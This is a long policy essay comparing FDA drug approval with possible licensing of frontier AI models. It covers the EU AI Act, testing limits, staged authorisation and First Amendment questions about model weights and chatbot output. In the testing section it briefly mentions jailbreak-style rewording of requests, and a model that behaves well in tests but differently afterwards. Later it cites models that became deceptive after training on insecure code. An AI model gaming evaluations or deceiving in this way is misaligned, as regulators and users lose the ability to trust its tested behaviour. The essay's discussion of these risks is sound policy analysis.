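It does so only in part, because the definition applies to AI systems, such as the bank's scoring tool, and not to the general-purpose models those systems are built on. The rules for models apply once a model is placed on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. But the preamble makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to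 others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model only to help its engineers design the next one could rely on that exception. The Act separately excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market.

Some duties do cover the period before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, and it can learn this before training ends. Once such a model is on the market, the developer must assess risks from its development as well as its use.

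The shared phrase can also mislead anyone who knows it from medicines law, because a general-purpose AI model needs no authorisation before it goes on the market. Its developer must document it and, if it is among the most capable models, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. European law thus covers weights released for free more clearly than a rule on sale would, but it leaves open much of the gap for models used in-house.

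## What a regulator would have to judge before approving an AI model

To approve the Ohio company's migraine drug, FDA must decide that one product, made in a particular way, is safe and effective for adults with migraine at the labelled dose. An official reviewing the Ohio AI company's frontier model would have no dose, disease or group of patients to judge it by. Customers might use the model to write software, mark homework or ask about a rash, and some would use it in ways the company had never considered.

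People were calling for an "FDA for AI" before anyone had worked out what the regulator would do. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper drawing on interviews with 20 experts, warned that general-purpose models might pose risks at least as great as those of devices in FDA's highest-risk class. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, thought the comparison with FDA had mostly relied on "vague metaphors", and tried to replace them with a list of conditions.

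### What FDA's method depends on

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has also written a history of FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. A requirement to test and report meets the definition only if the regulator can also refuse permission.

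The regulator's power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to test properly. They run more experiments than they otherwise would because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since they earn most from their newest products and will soon need permission for the next one.

The FDA can work this way because the drug industry has several features that Carpenter and Ezell doubt frontier AI shares.

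| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can say what the product is | A molecule | A model that developers and users can keep modifying |
| It knows who the companies are | The company that files the application | A few large developers, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Tests can measure the risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
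| Officials can see the testing | Registered trials, often in hospitals | Mostly private tests, documented inconsistently |
| Officials can see the development | Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | Large training runs may be detectable, small ones less so |

They consider the third row and the difficulty of enforcing any of the rules perhaps the most serious problems. They conclude that the conditions for approving AI might not exist yet, not that approval is impossible.

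### The use and the product

FDA weighs a drug's risks and benefits for a stated use. An AI company could state a narrow use for its model, such as writing software, but its customers would ignore the limit far more often than doctors prescribe drugs for uses not on the label.

A regulator could instead start from a list of harms and ask whether the model makes any of them too likely. This test is easier to apply, but it leaves out the model's benefits. The AI Now Institute objects that regulators cannot weigh risks against benefits when developers have never had to show what their products are good for.

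Tobacco law may be a better guide than drug law here, because FDA judges a new tobacco product against what people already use. An AI regulator could ask how much danger a new model would add. If hackers can already get the same help from a free model they can download, refusing the new one would achieve little. But under this test, each release makes the next one look more acceptable.

The regulator would also have to decide what it was approving. A drug tablet is the same in every pharmacy, but a developer can run the same weights with different instructions, filters and tools. A model that only answers questions becomes riskier when a customer connects it to a bank account. If the company sells access online, the regulator could approve the whole service, including its filters. If the company releases the weights, other people can remove the filters and retrain the model, so the regulator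 would have to judge everything they could plausibly turn it into.

### What a test can show

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

Software is much easier to test in bulk. A developer could put three million questions to a model and, if it made no dangerous mistakes, conclude by the same arithmetic that the rate was below one in a million. At a billion requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The conclusion holds only if the test questions are a fair sample of real ones. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works, and a random sample is unlikely to include the wording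 that does.

Developers use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators run. The stress tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Unlike an organ in a drug trial, a model might also learn to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

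Drug trials mostly measure harm to people who take the drug and have agreed to take part. Some of the worst risks from AI fall on other people. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the victims might never have used the model, and no ethical trial could measure the harm to them. The regulator would have to test for an earlier step, such as whether the model gives a novice useful laboratory advice, and then estimate how often that advice would lead to an attack. Officials have almost no data for that estimate, whereas they have decades of data on how liver damage affects patients.

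A regulator would have to judge how long an approval stays valid, because an AI developer may adjust a model every few weeks. If each adjustment needed a full review, the developer would put off safety fixes too. If none did, the developer could get a cautious version approved and then change it. FDA approves plans for future changes to devices, but these plans work only when the company can predict what a change will do.

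### Permission before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full procedure for approving frontier models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. The procedure would cover any model that a company planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

| Stage | The company | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describes the model, the timetable and the security measures, and predicts how capable the model will become | Decides whether training may begin |
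| During training | Plans an experiment to meet each requirement for release | Monitors the training and specifies the requirements |
| After training | Runs the experiments | Checks the results against the requirements |
| Release and afterwards | Keeps to the conditions and safety instructions | Issues a "deployment card" stating how the company may release the model |

The prediction in the first stage is a good idea even if Congress adopts nothing else from the plan. If a company predicts that its model will be poor at breaking into networks and the model turns out to be excellent at it, officials learn before release that the company does not understand its own training. They do not have to agree on how dangerous the model is to learn this.

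The hardest part of the plan is writing the list of requirements. *Certified Safe* lists this as a major challenge, along with designing reliable experiments, stopping companies from using models in-house without permission, limiting the harm to innovation, and the possibility that computing power is a poor way to identify risky models. The FAA can write detailed requirements for a wing because engineers understand how wings fail.

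Aviation's safety record is also less reassuring than the proposal suggests. The proposal cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a count that predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. The count also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346, because the airlines were foreign. The MAX crashes are more relevant to AI because the FAA had certified the aircraft as a modification of an older design and had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Regulators short of staff and expertise would be tempted to take both shortcuts with AI models.

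### Why a gate produces evidence

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent, and killed more than 100 people. The law did not require a safety test, and Congress introduced review before sale the following year.

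AI Now Institute argues that FDA's demand for evidence was valuable regardless of how well FDA spotted bad drugs. Companies knew little about how their own drugs worked until they had to produce evidence to enter the market. FDA's demands produced a body of knowledge that doctors and other researchers could then use. AI developers likewise have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their models, and after-the-fact fines are small enough for a large company to treat as a running cost.

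Drug companies' behaviour after approval supports the argument. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). They were much more diligent when they could not sell the drug until the work was finished.

An approval requirement can also produce a lot of useless evidence if the regulator asks for the wrong tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that FDA's standards improved alongside statistics and pharmacology over most of a century. They suggest that AI regulators could learn what to ask for from lighter rules on registration and reporting. But drug regulators learned many of their lessons from disasters such as Massengill's, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning this way is a poor fit for a technology whose worst accident might be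 impossible to recover from.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because a regulator can test whether a tool for reading X-rays works. For the general models these applications are built on, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread from one institution to others.

### What has changed since 2024

When the AI Now Institute finished its report in July 2024, it thought mandatory approval before release was a long way off. Congress now has a licensing bill before it, and some of the companies that would need licences support giving the government power to refuse approval.

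In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws because it thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. Amodei now believes the risks are clear, citing the hacking ability of the company's Mythos model.

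Amodei mentions drugs as a comparison but prefers the FAA as the model for a regulator. That suits his plan, since an aircraft has to meet a list of safety requirements, whereas FDA also judges whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, under which the evaluator cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan would need, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments, did not yet exist.

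Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, argued for an FDA-style system on a podcast on 6 October 2026. He said that anyone who invents a drug must persuade FDA before selling it, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. He guessed that only a year or two remained before things became much worse, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that he attended, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

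Hinton's main point is that developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Today they may release a model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, asks what it would take to get approval.

The burden of proof matters more for AI than for drugs because the tests are weaker. If no test can settle whether a model is safe, Hinton's rule, which requires the company to prove safety, would work as a ban. Under the present rule every release would go ahead, because a regulator has to prove danger to stop one. A workable law would have to define what evidence is enough, and it could require more before a company releases a model's weights for free than before it offers online access.

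### How medical regulators are approaching open-ended models

FDA already has to decide how to handle products built on general-purpose models. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about software that generates text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance and does not address whether FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

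The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices ranks each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from it. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, so it has a stake in the outcome.

| | A mistake would do less harm | A mistake would do more harm |
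|---|---|---|
| The software advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| The software acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company could not lower its product's ranking just by adding "talk to your doctor". FDA would also consider how a long conversation might develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

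FDA suggests testing such a product much as medicine assesses doctors. Examiners cannot put every patient in front of a trainee, so they sample the skills that matter. FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the software recognises an emergency, indicates when it is uncertain and stays within its purpose when a user tries to trick it. Software would also do badly if it were too cautious, for example by sending everyone to hospital. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software silently alongside real care or having actors play patients. Only some products would need a full study of patients in advance.

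A regulator can infer less from a sample of an AI model's answers than an examiner can from a similar sample of a trainee doctor's. People who can handle difficult cases can usually handle easy ones, but AI models can fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes the idea because a study before launch tests one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But drug companies' poor record on follow-up studies suggests that FDA would need a way to enforce the monitoring. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that FDA may need new legal powers for such monitoring.

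Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA would judge the finished medical product, not the general model inside it. A model's developer could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file about the model, which device companies could cite with permission. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses the capsule. The file would not authorise the model for any use.

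FDA thus keeps its method by continuing to judge each product for a specific intended use. In December 2025 it cleared a product from UpDoc that converses with patients through a language model, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it. This supports AI Now Institute's view that FDA's approach fits applications. FDA still doesn't have to decide whether the underlying model should be available for other uses, which is the harder question. Even for medical products, Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

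Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, which reported on 10 September 2026. The commission recommended staged authorisation, which it compared to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation if it performed well, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the first stage would take place with healthcare providers that could show they were ready. The government has not yet responded.

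Staged authorisation deals with two of the problems described earlier. The regulator sees the model in real use, which no set of test questions fully reproduces, while few people are exposed to its mistakes. The company can also update the model without restarting the authorisation process. A similar scheme could work for frontier models that companies sell online, starting with a small group of customers, but not for weights released for free, because a company cannot take them back.

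### Delay

Critics of the FDA have long argued that slow approval kills people who would have lived with earlier treatment, and that officials neglect these deaths because nobody can name the victims. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell from about 40 before a 1962 law required proof that drugs work to about 16 afterwards. Some of the fall had other causes, since drug research also became less productive in Britain, but few economists think the law had no effect.

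The American "drug lag" behind Europe later reversed. From 1992, Congress let FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), Downing, Aminawung and colleagues found that 64% of 190 new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. FDA's median review took 322 days, compared with 366 for the European agency.

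Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that this system will hold back medicines that AI helps to discover. Most of that time is spent on trials rather than FDA's review. An AI regulator that relied on automated tests could be much faster than FDA, but one that wanted to know how a model affected users' health or jobs might also have to wait years.

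FDA also approves drugs whose dangers appear only later. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Most later discoveries are less dramatic. A 2017 study in *JAMA*, also led by Downing, followed 222 new drugs that FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, FDA later issued a serious new warning or the company withdrew the drug. The first warning or withdrawal typically came about four years after approval.

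Both kinds of error would probably be worse with AI. A four-month review matters little for a drug that doctors will prescribe for 20 years, but it takes up much of the useful life of a model that its developer will replace in six months. And if a danger took four years to appear, millions of people might be using the model's successors by then. These figures are a reason to prefer a short review, with strong powers for the regulator after approval, to a long review that officials treat as final.

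### Advantage to large companies

The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AI Now Institute has little else in common with them, but it agrees that FDA's hurdles hinder competition and asks whether the licensing system Microsoft lobbied for would favour established companies.

Drug regulation gives them some support. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA's rules sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies after 1962. Large companies lost much less productivity, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company with a good reputation at the agency may get quicker approvals, which a newcomer cannot expect.

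Hinton's figure of a billion dollars is close to the median cost of bringing a new drug to market, which Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 at $985 million. Their estimate includes spending on failed drugs and the cost of tying up the money, so it is much higher than the cost of satisfying FDA about one product. If approval of an AI model cost $50 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train and 50% to the cost of one that took $100 million.

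A high threshold for review would spare most small developers. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train, and expected the figure to reach $1 billion by 2027. Companies that can spend that much can also afford a review. The objection about small developers becomes stronger if training gets cheaper, because Congress would then have to choose between exempting some capable models and requiring small companies to go through review. A partial solution, based on FDA's confidential files, would let a small company that builds on an approved model rely on the developer's evidence and test only what it has added.

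### Political misuse

A regulator that can block a model could also use that power to punish its developer. In 2011 FDA decided to let girls of any age buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. In 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent", and FDA approved unrestricted sales that June.

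The judge could reach that conclusion because FDA had a long record of similar decisions and an accepted way to test whether the product was safe. A court reviewing the refusal of an AI model would at first have neither, so it would struggle to tell a political decision from a cautious one. The Plan B dispute also took 18 months after Sebelius stepped in, and an AI developer that waited that long to win its case would have the right to release a model that was by then three generations old.

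Amodei proposes limiting the government's power to the four dangers he lists, basing decisions on outside assessments and adding protections against favouritism. The limit would help, since officials could not openly refuse a model for giving answers they disliked. But they could still exaggerate a listed risk, and the word "unacceptable" gives them plenty of discretion. The regulator would also have no power to stop a release if testers found a serious danger that nobody had thought to list.

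## Whether a permit to release an AI model is a permit to publish

A drug maker cannot plausibly complain of censorship when FDA keeps its pill off the market, but an AI company that needed a permit to release a model would have a better argument. Its product writes text, people use it to look things up, and the company can release the weights by posting a file online, much as a writer might post an essay. A court could accept that such a permit is permission to publish, although reading a medicine's "marketing authorisation" that way misunderstands the term.

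A court that treated a release permit as a permit to publish might start by presuming that the requirement was unconstitutional. The answer could also depend on whether the developer was releasing a research paper, source code, weights or paid access to a running model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wrote in late October that it was unclear whether weights are speech.

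### When the government may license speech

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that forbids expression until someone gives permission. American courts dislike it even more than punishment after publication, because the public cannot see the forbidden material to judge whether the ban was justified. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a newspaper over its attacks on local officials. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers often treat this as the test.

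The government can sometimes require a licence for expression if it follows strict procedures. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), because the board could keep a film off the screen for months while the exhibitor fought in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, combine *Freedman* with later rulings to list four safeguards:

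- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can have a court review a refusal.
- The government has the burden of justifying a refusal.

Courts require fewer procedural safeguards when a permit decision doesn't depend on what the applicant wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city did not need to follow the full *Freedman* procedure when issuing permits for large events in parks. Mark and Scher conclude that such content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards. That goes slightly too far, because the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let judges review their decisions.

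An AI company that challenged a permit requirement would therefore have to show that releasing a model is speech. Its case would be much stronger if it could also show that the regulator judged models by the content of their output.

### *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley*

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a licence to share an encryption program called Snuffle and his paper about it. The State Department refused, and he sued (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The trial court held that both the paper and the program's source code, the version that people write and read, were speech. It suggested that object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, was protected too.

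In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that source code can be protected speech, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The judges rejected the government's argument that code loses this protection because it also makes a computer do something, and they found that the licensing rules lacked adequate safeguards.

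People often cite *Bernstein* for more than it decided. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case with more judges and never replaced it, so the opinion has no legal force. The panel also expressly left open whether object code is protected, as Rozenshtein correctly notes, although Mark and Scher write that it denied protection. This matters because opponents of First Amendment protection for model weights compare weights to object code.

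Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence to export the code electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

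In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a computer program was speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Eric Corley, who ran a hacker magazine, had posted the program, which unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The order also barred him from linking to copies on other sites.

The court in *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny, a test the government often passes. The government must have an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than that reason requires. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government then needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

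### A research paper

A paper that explains how to train a better model is speech in the ordinary sense. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research as secret would lead to the kind of prior restraint at issue in the Pentagon Papers case, though they concede commercial research might get less protection than academic work. To block a paper, the government would have to show that it threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

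The argument for treating a paper as conduct is that it can serve as a recipe. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

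An AI paper would be harder to suppress than an article on hydrogen bombs, since the government already had direct evidence of what those bombs do. Readers of the AI paper would also need a great deal of computing power to use its methods. A permit system for models does not need the power to suppress papers, just as the FDA does not need to approve journal articles.

### Source code

Engineers write the code that trains and runs models, discuss it with colleagues and learn similar techniques in graduate courses. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects these algorithms. *Bernstein* and *Junger* support this conclusion, although neither case concerned AI.

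But anyone who downloads source code can also run it. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who objected that the reasoning in *Junger* would make almost anything speech. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Kerr's point is a good reason to reject the slogan "code is speech", but it is less persuasive against treating source code in particular as speech, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read.

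After *Corley*, courts would probably give code some protection but let the government regulate its function. A permit law could avoid most of this problem by exempting training code. Nobody can produce a frontier model from that code without data and expensive computers.

### Model weights

People do not write a model's weights, and even an expert cannot read them and say what they mean. Rozenshtein contrasts the list of numbers that training produces with a short program that anyone who knows basic Python can follow, and argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably not protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 essay about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, adds that courts have upheld limits on source code because of what it does, even though source code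 expresses far more than weights do.

People can't read an MP3 file any more than they can read a model's weights, yet the government could not license songs by describing them as lists of numbers. Rozenshtein similarly accepts that a ban on selling a video game would violate the First Amendment, even though its object code might not be speech, because players need the code to experience the game. He thinks weights differ because most people use models online and never need the file. That argument, which he made in 2024, would be weaker if many people came to depend on models they run themselves.

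In another 2024 essay for Lawfare, Paradis argues that restrictions on language models should face strict scrutiny because the models are models of "pure speech", though he concedes that this is contestable. A song file reproduces what the musicians recorded, whereas the same weights can produce a poem, a tax return or an attack on a computer network, depending on the user's request. It is therefore hard to say what message a developer sends by posting them. A developer could release weights as a protest against AI regulation, but Rozenshtein points out that the government could still restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the protest.

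The argument that weights are conduct is better overall, but a permit law could still be struck down. Thorlin (*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, 2026) thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models with public weights.

### Paid access to a running model

Charging for online access does not weaken the company's speech claim, since publishers sell books too. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers in two ways.

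The first is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the American reader's rights, not the foreign author's. Barthold concludes that readers have a right to a chatbot's answers even if no person composed them. He also argues that the government can't get around this right by regulating the company instead. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction partly because making sellers answerable for every book would leave the public with fewer books.

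Barthold also argues that AI companies act as editors because they choose training data, set the model's objectives and decide what it should refuse to do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies engage in expression when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show. But the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A chatbot falls between the two, because the company sets its general manner while the user decides what it talks about.

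The 2024 *Lawfare* essay rejects the comparison with an editor. Developers build models to generate almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes to be true. A chatbot can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, even though OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them. The essay treats the model as a tool for expression and argues that the First Amendment protects tools less than speech itself.

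This objection does not defeat Barthold's argument about readers, because that argument does not depend on what the company knows or means. The argument also makes it hard to dismiss a chatbot as a mere product. Barthold writes that a book is a product too, but that being distressing does not make it defective.

Barthold's argument is weaker for models that act. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, nobody is reading its output to form an opinion. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit refused to give full First Amendment protection to software that generated signals for trading currency futures, because customers were meant to follow the signals mechanically. Barthold writes mainly about the text people get from chatbots, and accepts that the government can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity. He dismisses the danger of a superhuman model whose goal is to harm people as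 too speculative to guide the law.

### *Garcia* and other recent rulings

In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, had to consider whether a chatbot's words are speech. A teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the company, which asked Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

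In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Conway refused to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model. But Conway allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive information. She also let product-liability claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed.

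Barthold thinks this search for human choice is wrong and unworkable. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade even though they let almost any group march and did not edit the groups' messages. But the organisers could at least see who was applying, whereas a developer cannot know in advance what its model will say in millions of private conversations.

The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. She had ruled only that she was not ready to treat the output as speech at that early stage. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a lawsuit after a death, not a permit before release. A court could allow such a lawsuit and still reject a permit requirement, because the presumption against prior restraint applies only to the permit.

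In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a case about personalised social media feeds, the Ninth Circuit also drew on Barrett's opinion and held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. If courts take the same approach to AI, they may protect a chatbot that discusses politics but not a model that operates machinery.

FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief supporting the First Amendment argument in *Garcia*, gives an example in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* of what officials might do if courts left chatbots unprotected. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He framed the answer as consumer misrepresentation. A licensing agency with the same attitude could make a developer change a model's political answers before release.

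### What FDA's structure can contribute

An AI law could copy section 505(a) by banning the release of a model without a permit, but that wording alone would not make the law constitutional. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia city's ban on distributing literature without written permission, whether the distributor sold it or gave it away. The ordinance had much the same form as section 505(a), which survives because it covers pills rather than pamphlets. Congress therefore cannot avoid the question of what a model is by wording the ban carefully.

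FDA's reasons for refusing a drug help more, because they have nothing to do with ideas. The *Lawfare* essay compares AI safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. This comparison suits some grounds for refusing a model better than others:

| Reason for refusing the model | How it looks under the First Amendment |
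|---|---|
| It can break into computers by itself | Mostly about function |
| It gives users instructions for making a pathogen | About function, but the regulator has to judge text that people read |
| It is too persuasive or politically slanted | About ideas, so the refusal would probably fail |

Mark and Scher acknowledge that tests for biological risks may count as restrictions on content. They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict, and did not require proof of an imminent attack. But the Court emphasised that people remained free to speak independently of those groups. A developer that posts weights for everyone is not working with those groups, so *Holder* supports the government's interest in preventing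 attacks better than it supports a ban on general release.

Training a model to pass even a narrow safety test could change what it says on other subjects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which some models trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. This risk does not make the test a form of censorship, but it is a reason for the regulator to specify the danger and let the developer choose how to reduce it.

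FDA's separate rules for claims would carry over easily to AI. A regulator could punish a company for lying to customers about its model's safety without treating the model's answers as advertising. An AI law could also depend less on speech than drug law does. FDA often needs a seller's claims to decide whether a product such as walnuts is a drug, but a regulator could identify a frontier model by its computing power or measured abilities, whatever the company said about it.

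Rules that force a company to disclose information are less legally secure. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for factual disclosures. He also warned that xAI, which challenged the law, might eventually win. The case is on appeal. Courts could apply a stricter test to required safety reports than to training-data summaries if the reports make a company give opinions on disputed risks.

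FDA's drug rule expressly protects scientific exchange, and Congress could copy that protection for papers, talks and probably source code. Weights are harder to exempt. Unlike a drug, a model's weights can be attached to a paper about it, and other scientists may need them to check the results. But if the exemption covered public weights, any developer could avoid the permit by calling its release research.

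Congress could instead adapt the exemption for drug trials and let developers share weights with qualified researchers who agreed not to pass them on. That would work if weights are a product, but if they are speech, officials would be choosing who may read a publication.

The comparison with drugs fails most clearly when the regulator refuses a permit. A pill conveys no message, so when FDA refuses one, patients lose a treatment but can still read everything written about it. When a regulator refuses a model because it helps hackers, the public also loses the model's answers about history, religion and the government. If the company offers the model online, the regulator could often require a filter instead and leave those answers available. It has no equally good option if the company publishes the weights, because users can remove the filter. The company therefore has a stronger claim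 to be a speaker when it offers online access, and the government has a stronger need to block the whole release when the company publishes the weights.

### Who has to prove what

Under *Freedman*, a censor who wants to stop a film has to go to court and prove that the law allows the ban, whereas a drug company has to prove its case to FDA. An FDA-style permit for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a court that treated the permit as a content-based licence for speech would probably strike it down.

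| Safeguard | Licence based on the content of speech | FDA approval of a new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials need narrow, definite criteria | The statute lists grounds for refusal, but safety is a matter of judgement |
| Prompt decision | A short, fixed period | 180 days by statute, unless the company agrees to longer |
| Court review | A quick ruling by a judge | An appeal after a formal refusal, with deference to FDA on the facts |
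| Burden of proof | On the government | On the company |

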